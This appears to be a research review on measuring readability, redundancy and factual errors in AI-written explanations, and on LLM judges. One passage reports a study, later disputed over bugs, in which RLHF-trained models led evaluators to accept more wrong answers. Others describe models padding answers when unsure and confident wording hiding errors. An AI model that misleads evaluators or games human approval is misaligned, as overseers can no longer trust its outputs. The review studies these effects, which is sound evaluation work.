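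Abbreviations make a text score as easier to read on Flesch-Kincaid. A medical abstract full of terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored at tenth-grade level, while Llama 3.3 gave it the lowest possible readability score. Cachola and colleagues used both measures to rank ten collections of scientific summaries by readability. Computer science abstracts written for specialists ranked second on Flesch-Kincaid and last with Llama.

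In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) found readability formulas more useful, though still worse than language models. They used five collections, two of which contain answers to "why" questions for readers at elementary, high school or graduate level. The table reports Kendall's tau, with signs adjusted so that higher values always mean better agreement.

| Collection | Flesch reading ease | Count of difficult words | Llama 3.3 70B, three prompts |
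|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" answers selected by people | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.68–0.73 |
| "Why" answers from GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Excerpts from books and Wikipedia | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50–0.59 |
| School science explanations | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.52–0.61 |

Both studies used scientific summaries from the same research project, but they compared readability formulas against different standards. Belem and colleagues used the level of complexity that a science writer had aimed for, and Kendall's tau for Flesch reading ease was 0.32. Cachola and colleagues used readers' ratings, and tau was 0.15. Formulas may therefore be better at detecting that a writer tried to simplify a text than at predicting whether readers will find it easy.

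Counting difficult words did better than the Flesch formula in three of the five collections. For GPT-4's answers, even total word count had a tau of 0.46, because people tended to judge its longer answers as more advanced.

Belem and colleagues also analysed the reasons people gave for their judgments of 90 of GPT-4's answers. The most common reason was wording, but people often gave two others that counting syllables doesn't measure. They called some answers elementary because of their examples and analogies, and assigned others to high school or university because that is where students learn the subject.

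Language models are imperfect raters too. When one of the three prompts asked Llama to score the school science explanations from 0 to 100, 81 percent of its scores were one of three numbers. Another model was trained to rate clarity, coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure together. Its scores had almost no correlation with human judgments, perhaps because nearly all the texts were already clear and coherent. Both studies used language models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

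### Easy for whom?

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of readability. Cachola and colleagues point out that most of the formulas come from education, where a text is readable if it suits a certain school grade. A plain-language summary is readable if it gives an adult without specialist knowledge a general understanding of the research. That depends on whether the summary explains its terms and how much background it assumes, and the formulas measure neither.

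Explaining a term helps a lay reader but makes the text longer for an expert. A lung specialist doesn't need to learn that acute respiratory distress syndrome is serious, and would rather know which chemicals the breath test measures and how many patients took part. Replacing those details with definitions makes the summary easier for the public but less useful to the specialist.

Readability and coverage can conflict in the same way. "Ice is light for its size, so it floats" has nine one-syllable words and scores 113 on the Flesch formula, far above H's 70. It may be enough for a young child, but it contains only one of the four key points used to measure coverage here, and a chemistry student would not learn about the lattice or its bonds from it.

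Cachola and colleagues' best prompt told the language model to assume an adult reader and defined the lowest score as a text that requires expert knowledge. A prompt can specify a different reader, which the Flesch formula can't account for. But a rating for one kind of reader doesn't show whether the text has what another kind needs.

### Coherent and false

An explanation can be false and still do well on all of these measures. This one is invented:

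> Ice floats because it traps air. As water freezes, bubbles of air collect between its crystals. The air makes the ice lighter than water, so the ice stays at the surface.

Ice often contains bubbles, but clear ice without them also floats, so the explanation gives the wrong cause. Air appears in every sentence, so its column in the entity grid has no gaps. No sentence contradicts another or the claim that ice floats, and a reader would have little reason to ask a question. The text scores about 84 on the Flesch formula, which rates it as easier to read than the true explanation in H.

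A coherence measure can reliably expose a factual error only when the text contradicts itself. Chang and colleagues describe two errors in summaries of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, while GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. Someone who had not read the novel could notice GPT-4's mistake but would have no reason to doubt Claude 2's claim.

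Even then, the contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. Suppose text M also said that water at 4 °C sinks below water at 0 °C because it is denser. This true sentence would contradict M's false claim that water is densest at 0 °C, and M would lose its local coherence. Either correcting the false claim or deleting the true sentence would restore that coherence.

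## How is redundancy measured?

The last sentence of text M, the model-generated explanation of why ice floats, repeats the first in different words. Deleting it would lose no information, but including it raises M's F1@K. A completely accurate explanation could contain many such sentences.

Raters often use "redundant" for three different faults, each of which needs its own measure. A text can repeat the same words, repeat the same meaning in other words, or include true material that doesn't help to answer the question.

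### Repeated wording

The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that have already occurred in the text. M has 47 pairs of neighbouring words within its sentences, and no pair occurs twice, so it scores 0. If its last sentence were an exact copy of its first, M would have 44 pairs, and 9 of them would be repeats.

Another measure is the compression ratio, a text's original size divided by its compressed size. Programs like zip store a repeated string once and then refer back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratio also tends to rise with length, so it is useful only for comparing texts of similar length. M is too short for the ratio to be very informative.

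A program can also compare sentences in pairs. *ISEE* (2026), which scores descriptions of database fields, uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. M's first and last sentences share 5 of 18 words, which gives 0.28. "Hydrogen bonds hold the lattice together" and "Covalent bonds hold the lattice together" share 5 of 7, or 0.71, although they contradict each other. Any threshold low enough to flag M's repetition would also flag this pair.

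### Repeated meaning

An entailment model can test whether two claims imply each other. In M, claim 1 (ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water) and claim 6 (ice stays at the surface because of its lower density) imply each other, so one of M's six claims is redundant.

This two-way test misses vaguer restatements. "Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes" implies "Water expands as it freezes", but not the reverse, so a text could add the vaguer claim without penalty. Testing in one direction would catch these restatements but would also penalise good reasoning. If water expands as it freezes, ice must be less dense than water, and an explanation of why ice floats needs to state that step.

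Embeddings offer a cheaper test. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, count a claim as a repeat if its similarity to another claim is at least 0.92, then calculate:

repetition rate = repeated claims / all claims

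They count only one claim from each duplicate pair. If claims 1 and 6 reached the threshold, M's repetition rate would be 1/6, or 0.17. *ISEE* counts every sentence in a redundant pair, so two of M's four sentences would be redundant, and the rate for the same repetition would be 0.5, three times as high.

No similarity threshold perfectly separates repeats from new information. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can have a similarity of about 0.94, though they report different events. When Tran and colleagues checked flagged pairs by hand, about 72 percent were true duplicates. Another 26 percent were near-paraphrases, and annotators disagreed about whether these were redundant. The check covered only flagged pairs, so it doesn't show how many repeats fell below the threshold.

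Splitting a text into claims can also create repeats that the writer never made. On one benchmark, 5.7 percent of the claims a model produced were repeats when it followed FActScore's splitting instructions, compared with 1.9 percent when the same model followed Tran and colleagues' instructions.

### Material the question doesn't need

A person or a language model can find irrelevant material by asking whether each claim helps to answer the question. Claim 5 in M, about the temperature at which water is densest, would fail this test even if the temperature were correct. The relevance filters used with factuality scores apply a similar test, and they often remove claims that people would keep.

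*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applies a stricter test to reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer. It finds the earliest point from which the model can reach the correct answer and counts everything after that as redundant. M's first sentence already answers the question, so by this test the other 41 of its 51 words, or 80 percent, would be redundant. But those words include two key points, the open lattice and the 9 percent expansion. The test suits traces better than explanations, because the purpose of a trace is to reach an answer, whereas the reader of an explanation also wants the reasons.

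Another approach measures how far a text can be shortened, without separating the three faults. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) has a language model shorten an answer in three ways: by paraphrasing it, by selecting its most relevant sentences and by deleting unnecessary words. The answer scores as more concise if more of its original length remains on average. With GPT-4o, the scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of conciseness, compared with −0.11 when GPT-4o rated the answers directly. But half of the test was easy, because GPT-4o had produced the wordy answers by padding existing ones with repetition and filler. A word count might have done nearly as well.

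### Rubrik's CUBE

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUBE, the largest collection of explanations with ratings of conciseness. It contains 26,420 explanations of why the writer chose an answer to a multiple-choice question. Seven people wrote 2,420 of them, and six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral) wrote 4,000 each. The questions came from four tasks: choosing the most likely continuation of a story, naming a logical fallacy, answering questions about a passage, and grading an English learner's essay.

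The rubric, called Rubrik, sorts explanations into three types, each of which must also meet the requirements of the types above it in the table.

| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice and a reason for it | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence |
| Justification | Evidence for the reason | Plausible evidence |
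| Argument | Emotional appeals, or words that convey the writer's attitude | A clear stance |

Evaluators answer yes or no to each requirement. They assign no type to an explanation without a reason. If a commentary fails any of its six qualities, they rate it "bad" and do not evaluate it further. Conciseness covers all three faults described above because it requires a text to have no redundant, irrelevant or excess sentences. Rubrik does not test factuality, and evaluators had to ignore whether the chosen answer was correct.

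Most explanations were justifications, and few were bad. Lack of conciseness was a fault in 97 percent of the bad commentaries by the four openly available models and 99 percent of those by GPT-4o and Claude. Cohesion and word choice were rarely the problem. Bad commentaries by people mainly lacked coherence, although the language-assessment experts among the writers had more trouble with grammar.

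These percentages are shares of a small group, so they don't mean that almost all model-generated explanations are wordy. They also leave out most of the collection. Two experts and GPT-4o evaluated 920 explanations, 480 of them written by models. GPT-4o alone evaluated another 4,140, and the remaining 21,360 were not evaluated.

One bad explanation answered a question that quoted someone urging Luke to eat sheep's brains because children elsewhere were starving. The explanation correctly identified this as an appeal to emotion, but first repeated what the question said about the food and the starving children. Comparing the explanation's sentences only with each other would miss this repetition, because the repeated words are in the question.

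### Do evaluators agree on what is redundant?

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 between their two experts on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual requirements. The measure, which they designed, gives partial credit when evaluators choose different types, so "commentary" against "justification" counts as 67 percent agreement. One expert classed 221 of the 920 explanations as arguments, while the other classed 422 as arguments. Command R+, which the researchers also tried as an evaluator, called 894 of the 920 justifications and still scored 0.83 and 0.87. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that evaluators can tell the types apart.

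For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in writing, language technology and related fields what makes text "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. Three professional copy-editors then marked passages in news articles and short answers to search queries. Their agreement, measured with a standard coefficient that corrects for chance, was 0.55 on density (the amount of substance for the length), 0.24 on relevance and 0.15 on structure. The structure category combines repetition with formulaic sentence patterns, so the study gives no agreement figure for repetition alone.

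Relevance was the best predictor of whether an editor would call a text slop, followed by density and tone, which includes verbosity. For the short answers, factual errors and structure mattered most.

GPT-5 rarely marked the same passages as the editors. When the researchers asked it about one fault at a time in the news articles, the editors had also marked only 25 percent of the text it marked for structure and 5 percent of the text it marked for relevance. Some of this mismatch must come from disagreements among the editors.

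### Padding when a model is uncertain

Redundant text can be a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens (words or parts of words) as verbose.

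The researchers identified five patterns in verbose answers that weren't fully correct: repeating the question, listing several answers, being vague, adding detail and adding formatting. As an example of vagueness, one model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large. GPT-4o was verbose in 29 percent of its answers on average, and in 50 percent of those about books and film scripts.

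Verbose answers contained less of the correct answer's wording, even though a longer answer has more chances to include the right words. The gap averaged 9 to 20 percentage points across the models, depending on the dataset. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which did 9 points better on one dataset when it was verbose. Uncertainty also rose with answer length in the four models the researchers examined for it.

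Hard questions could cause both padding and errors, so these results don't show that padding causes errors. Manrique and colleagues found that longer answers about Colombian law tended to be more correct. That doesn't conflict with these results, because a full answer to a legal question needs many words, while the answers here needed three at most. In a small test closer to explanation, Zhang and colleagues asked two models to reason in steps of fewer than ten tokens. Responses that broke the limit did 11 to 25 points worse.

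### Verbosity in newer models

Newer models have not become reliably briefer. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short response is enough, such as a question about the freezing point of water. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest response that was still correct and clear, then measured:

excess length = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the shortest sufficient response)

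GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the briefest model overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation of 0.21 is weak enough to be due to chance.

Explanations need to be longer, so comparing them with experts' answers is more informative. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, using 363 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about the languages engineers use to design digital circuits. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 each answered a share of the questions, with no instruction to be brief. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with those the questioners had accepted.

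| Judgment | Accepted human answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded with background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The gap in redundancy is very large, but it includes more than repetition. The engineers had to mark repeated, overlapping and off-topic answers under one heading, and much of what they marked was alternative solutions. They could also see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced them. Answers to conceptual questions, which are the most like requests for an explanation, were less redundant than answers to requests for code.

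Despite the extra material, 49 percent of the models' answers did not fully cover the accepted answer. Hu and colleagues then had models revise such answers through a structured debate, which removed 37 percent of the alternative solutions and 31 percent of the background without reducing agreement with the accepted answers.

### When repetition helps

M's last sentence, which follows one about the lattice and one about temperature, returns to the question and connects low density with floating. A pupil who has lost track of the explanation may need this repetition, but a chemist would gain nothing from it. The best amount of repetition therefore depends on the reader and the purpose, and a score that penalises every repeat rests on the assumption that the reader understood the point the first time.

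Repeated words can also show readers that sentences are about the same thing, so Rubrik counts words that recur across sentences as a sign of cohesion. If a writer replaced "ice" with "the solid", "the frozen phase" and "the crystal" in successive sentences, a count of repeated words would fall, but the explanation would be harder to follow.

Ghafari and colleagues warn that elaboration in teaching may look redundant but still be necessary. Borisov and colleagues plan to add teaching tasks to their benchmark as a control, so that it doesn't reward extreme brevity. Neither study tested whether a restatement helps people learn. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of pupils M and another group M without its last sentence, then ask both groups why ice floats.

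In CUBE, the evaluators assumed an adult academic reader with good English, but some explanation writers wrote for researchers and others for students. One writer complained that nobody had specified the reader. An explanation written for students could therefore fail on conciseness because it included sentences that students would need.

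## Do human readers notice false statements in fluent text?

Readers catch some false statements in fluent text and miss many others, even when researchers ask them to find errors and let them look things up. For example, text M's claims about covalent bonds and 0 °C are false, but nothing in its wording shows this.

### How many errors readers miss

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions sentence by sentence and found errors in 52 percent of them. Misunderstandings of the question were more common than false facts. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is no guide to current models.

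Twelve programmers rated pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, without knowing which was which. They could search the web and run the code, but still failed to recognise wrong answers 39 percent of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65 percent of comparisons, so ChatGPT's style did not generally lead them to choose its answers. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77 percent were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly, so a programmer who ignored correctness would also have chosen mostly wrong ChatGPT answers. These percentages are rough because they come from only 56 pairs of ratings.

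*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after models were trained on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluators judged computer programs and answers to questions about a long passage. On the questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one kind of feedback and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. The models' answers were hardly more correct after the training.

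This increase is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training setup. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. In a LessWrong version, they say they don't dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The reported bugs concern the training, so they have less bearing on the acceptance rates before training. Evaluators then accepted 41 to 47 percent of the wrong answers, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers to each question.

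### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

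| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors in cautious texts more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive texts less than a tenth as often. Cautious texts contained fewer errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. If the crowd workers had noticed errors equally well in both tones, they would have marked more of the assertive texts, but they marked fewer.

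The researchers' counts are an imperfect standard because they checked only about 60 texts per instruction and knew what they were testing for. But the difference between the two tones is too large for a few misjudged texts to explain.

Tone also complicates comparisons between human and model-generated text. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowd workers marked factual errors in 8.3 percent of the human-written reference texts and in 4.2 to 6.9 percent of the texts by four models. The researchers did not check the workers' marks in that experiment, so the lower rates might mean that the models' texts were more accurate or that their more confident tone led workers to miss errors.

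### Length and density

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers scored how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as the error detectors described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. Readers scored 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

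In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers trusted short explanations more than the shortest version, and long ones more still. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with long explanations, where they scored 0.54, than with the shortest version, where they scored 0.57.

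These scores are low partly because of the study's design. The researchers assigned the statements of confidence regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right, so trusting them didn't help readers. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, which included university-level science. Specialists might have made better use of the extra detail. But people often ask for explanations of things they don't understand, so the result applies to many ordinary readers.

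A long list of references may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They often gave high marks to long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. In one round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and none of the evaluators objected.

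The study was small, and the evaluators belonged to the research team. It didn't compare the same answer with and without references, so it can't show that the references caused the high marks. It does show that academics looking for errors can overlook an obvious contradiction in a long answer.

### Experts and lay readers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares how AI experts and lay people judged the same explanations of a program's decisions about loans and diabetes risk. Nine experts and eleven lay people rated replies from 20 dialogues, though most did not rate every dialogue. Each dialogue came with one reply built from a fixed template and one written by an OpenAI model. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

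| Quality | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay people: template | Lay people: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and lay people both found the model's replies more coherent and more useful than the template replies. The experts rated the model's replies less correct, while the lay people rated them slightly more correct. The lay people's difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so the safer conclusion is that they did not notice the lower accuracy the experts saw.

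The gap between the model's replies and the templates was largest for explanations of which inputs had influenced the decision. The model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart, and the experts gave its replies 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. The lay people also gave the model lower marks for these explanations (3.29 against 3.91), though the difference was not statistically significant, and they still preferred its replies overall.

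Raters in this study had to judge "factual correctness" using only the information provided and count any addition as incorrect, even if it was plausible. They were therefore judging consistency with the source, and an expert who followed the instructions would have marked down true background information. Agreement was also extremely low. Among the three most consistent raters in each group, Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, compared with almost 0.5 for coherence. The experts' ratings of individual replies are therefore uninformative, though their average may still be informative.

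In the Stack Overflow study, Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how familiar programmers were with a topic and how often they missed errors. With twelve participants, though, they could have detected only a very strong relation.

### Why readers miss errors

The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Readers notice at once whether a sentence is clear, but checking whether it is true takes effort, so they judge its truth by its clarity. Oliveira and colleagues connect their results to psychological research on such mental shortcuts. Seven of the twelve programmers similarly told the researchers that they had believed a wrong answer because ChatGPT's explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read.

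The experiments support only part of this account. If ease of reading were the main cause, crowd workers should have marked fewer errors in simple texts than in complex ones. Hosking and colleagues found no significant difference, and the rate was slightly higher for simple texts. There is better evidence for confident wording and length, because researchers varied each one and measured its effect. A text can be easy to read without being confident or long.

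Checking also takes time. In the Stack Overflow study, researchers spent about 216 hours labelling 517 answers, or about 25 minutes per answer. The programmers had 20 minutes and got through about five pairs of answers, or about two minutes per answer. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers were also labelling other faults, but the difference in time helps explain why they found errors that the programmers missed.

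The evaluators in the RLHF experiment had even less time relative to the amount of text. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. They used all three minutes they were given and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, but motivation can't make up for a lack of time to read the evidence.

### High ratings and practical use

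Even an explanation without errors may not help a reader judge whether to rely on a prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Such narratives had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. In the new study, two language models acted as readers and made all 2,730 judgments, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

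In one experiment, the models estimated how far a forecast was from the true value. They were right 45 percent of the time without a narrative, 48 percent with the correct narrative and 46 percent with one written for a different week. None of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding a text raised confidence, whatever its content. But the increase for the wrong narrative was small and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the conclusion is tentative.

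A second experiment had a clearer result. The researchers altered the input data to make the forecasts unreliable, and the narratives explained these forecasts as if nothing were wrong. The models recognised 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 15 percent with one. The share of sound forecasts they rejected also fell, from 5.0 to 1.7 percent. The narratives may therefore have made the models more likely to accept any forecast, rather than worse at telling the two kinds apart. Either effect would be harmful if a person relied on the explanation to decide when to ignore a forecast.

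### Designing a better rating task

A rating task can be designed to reduce these problems. If raters give text M one mark for overall quality, its clear opening and thorough explanation may outweigh both errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A yes-or-no question about factual errors directs attention to factuality, but a rater who finds the error about bonds can answer "yes" and stop. If raters judge each of the six atomic claims, they also have to consider the claim about 0 °C.

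Claim-by-claim rating plausibly has an advantage over a single overall mark, but none of these experiments compared the two directly. Raters who see only separate claims also can't judge coherence, and splitting the text carelessly may hide a false causal link.

Giving raters a separate scale for each quality does not reliably keep their judgments separate. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. This did not make the texts less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowd workers still marked more factual errors in these texts, probably because a bad first impression affected their other judgments. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also mixed up their criteria, for example by judging an answer's correctness by how detailed it was.

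The order of the questions matters too. Crowd workers' overall scores reflected specific errors in a text more closely when the workers had just checked for those errors. Asking about errors first is useful if the overall score is meant to include accuracy, but scores from the two procedures aren't comparable.

Raters also need evidence they can use in the time available. For the claim that water is densest at 0 °C, one sentence from a textbook giving the figure as 4 °C is more useful than the whole chapter. However, if someone chooses the wrong sentence for the raters, they will probably repeat the mistake.

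A model could state its uncertainty to help ordinary readers, who won't check every claim. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only readers' estimates from cases where the stated confidence matched the model's own probability. Readers' confidence then matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were no better at answering the questions themselves. A reader who learns that a model is unsure whether water is densest at 0 °C has a reason to look it up, but still doesn't know the right temperature.

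### How far trained raters agree

Researchers test every automatic method against human judgments, even though the crowd workers and programmers described here missed many errors. Trained raters with evidence and enough time do a different job from those readers, and nobody has found a better standard than their judgments.

Two of the Stack Overflow researchers reached an agreement (kappa) of only 0.45 when they first labelled the same 20 answers. After they discussed their disagreements, merged overlapping labels and rewrote unclear definitions, kappa rose to 0.79 and then to 0.83 on new answers. Readers who see only the final figure can't tell how much the result depends on these shared rules. Other researchers with the same expertise but different rules might label the answers differently.

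Even careful raters sometimes disagree or miss errors. Annotators in the audit by Amatya and colleagues disagreed on about a fifth of the claims, and specialists in the DeepFact study missed errors when working alone. A difference of a few percentage points between two automatic methods may therefore be smaller than the uncertainty in the human labels.

High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. The second experiment used a similar procedure, and in texts written without special instructions, crowd workers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. Raters who miss the same errors will agree with each other, so a study needs some texts with known errors to find out how many its raters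 miss.

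## Can a language model judge another model's explanations?

A language model grades explanations much as a human rater would on some qualities, but a plausible explanation can lead it to accept a wrong answer. Researchers use language models as graders, called LLM judges, because they can grade thousands of explanations for far less money than human raters. Human readers also miss many errors in fluent text, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a judge's grades are correct.

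### How an LLM judge works

The prompt gives the judge model a text, the quality to grade and a scale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the main choices in designing such a test. A judge can score one text, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference text. Researchers can also combine several judges into a "jury".

A prompt for judging text M might include the question about ice, a definition of factuality as whether the statements are true of the world, and an instruction to give a score from 1 to 5. Without a reference text, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to find M's two errors. If text H were the reference, the judge could use it to find the error about bonds but not the one about 0 °C. If the judge only had to choose between H and M, its choice wouldn't show how many errors it had found.

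G-Eval, from 2023, helped make this approach popular. It gave GPT-4 the definition of one quality, had the model write out evaluation steps, and then asked for a score. The final score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If those probabilities were 0.1 for a 5, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 3, the score would be 3.8. But according to *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025), G-Eval scored model-written summaries higher than human ones regardless of quality. This makes it a poor tool for comparing human and model writers.

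Small differences in the prompt can change what a score means. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that tested language models as judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. One prompt didn't define fluency, another used a new definition, and the third added a confusing term to the original definition. The human raters scored from 1 to 5, but the judges' scales ranged from 3 points to 100.

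*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two LLM judges with experts on 320 summaries from SummEval. Their agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency, which is worse than chance. The fluency result may be partly because the judges were prompted to look for formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

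Many judges also give reasons for their scores, but these reasons may have little influence on the score, so convincing reasons are weak evidence that the score is sound. Terentowicz and colleagues had three models list a text's errors before scoring it, then altered the list and had the models score the text again. In one test, they added to the list an error of maximum severity that covered the whole text, with a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality. The score stayed the same in 29 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model and the texts.

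### Replacing one of several human raters

Brassard and colleagues had five people rate each of the 3,500 explanations in ACORN. They then replaced one of the five ratings, chosen at random, with a language model's and measured whether agreement fell. With the three larger models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral), agreement stayed the same or rose for most qualities. On those qualities, a rating from one of these models was about as close to the other ratings as a person's was.

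Replacing all five people worked less well, with GPT-4o's ratings having an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. The best model for each quality reached 0.93 on whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, but only 0.54 on whether it contains unnecessary information. These judges are therefore least reliable on redundancy, a common fault in models' own writing.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could make up for a shortage of human raters. The majority rating of two people and a model correlated at 0.83 with that of all five people, compared with 0.89 for three people. When three or four people had already rated an explanation, adding a model made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. The test favours human raters because the third person's rating was also part of the five-person majority. The models date from 2024, so newer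 ones may do better.

Correlations like these don't measure how strict a judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human average and the strictest 189 points below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores from different judges, or from two versions of one judge, therefore can't be compared directly.

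### Length

LLM judges often rate longer answers higher, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustments for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. The physicians' review of the answers isn't finished, so the longer ones may have been better.

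*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that length had almost no effect on the verdicts of 21 judges that chose between pairs of answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, since even a judge that assessed only content would probably choose the longer answer somewhat more often. The order of the answers mattered more. Depending on the judge, the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19 percentage points.

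Neither result separates length from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves. Three of five judges preferred the padded version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude preferred the shorter version (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter version lacked necessary content, all five usually chose the longer one. The bias therefore varies between judges, so a test of one judge is weak evidence about another.

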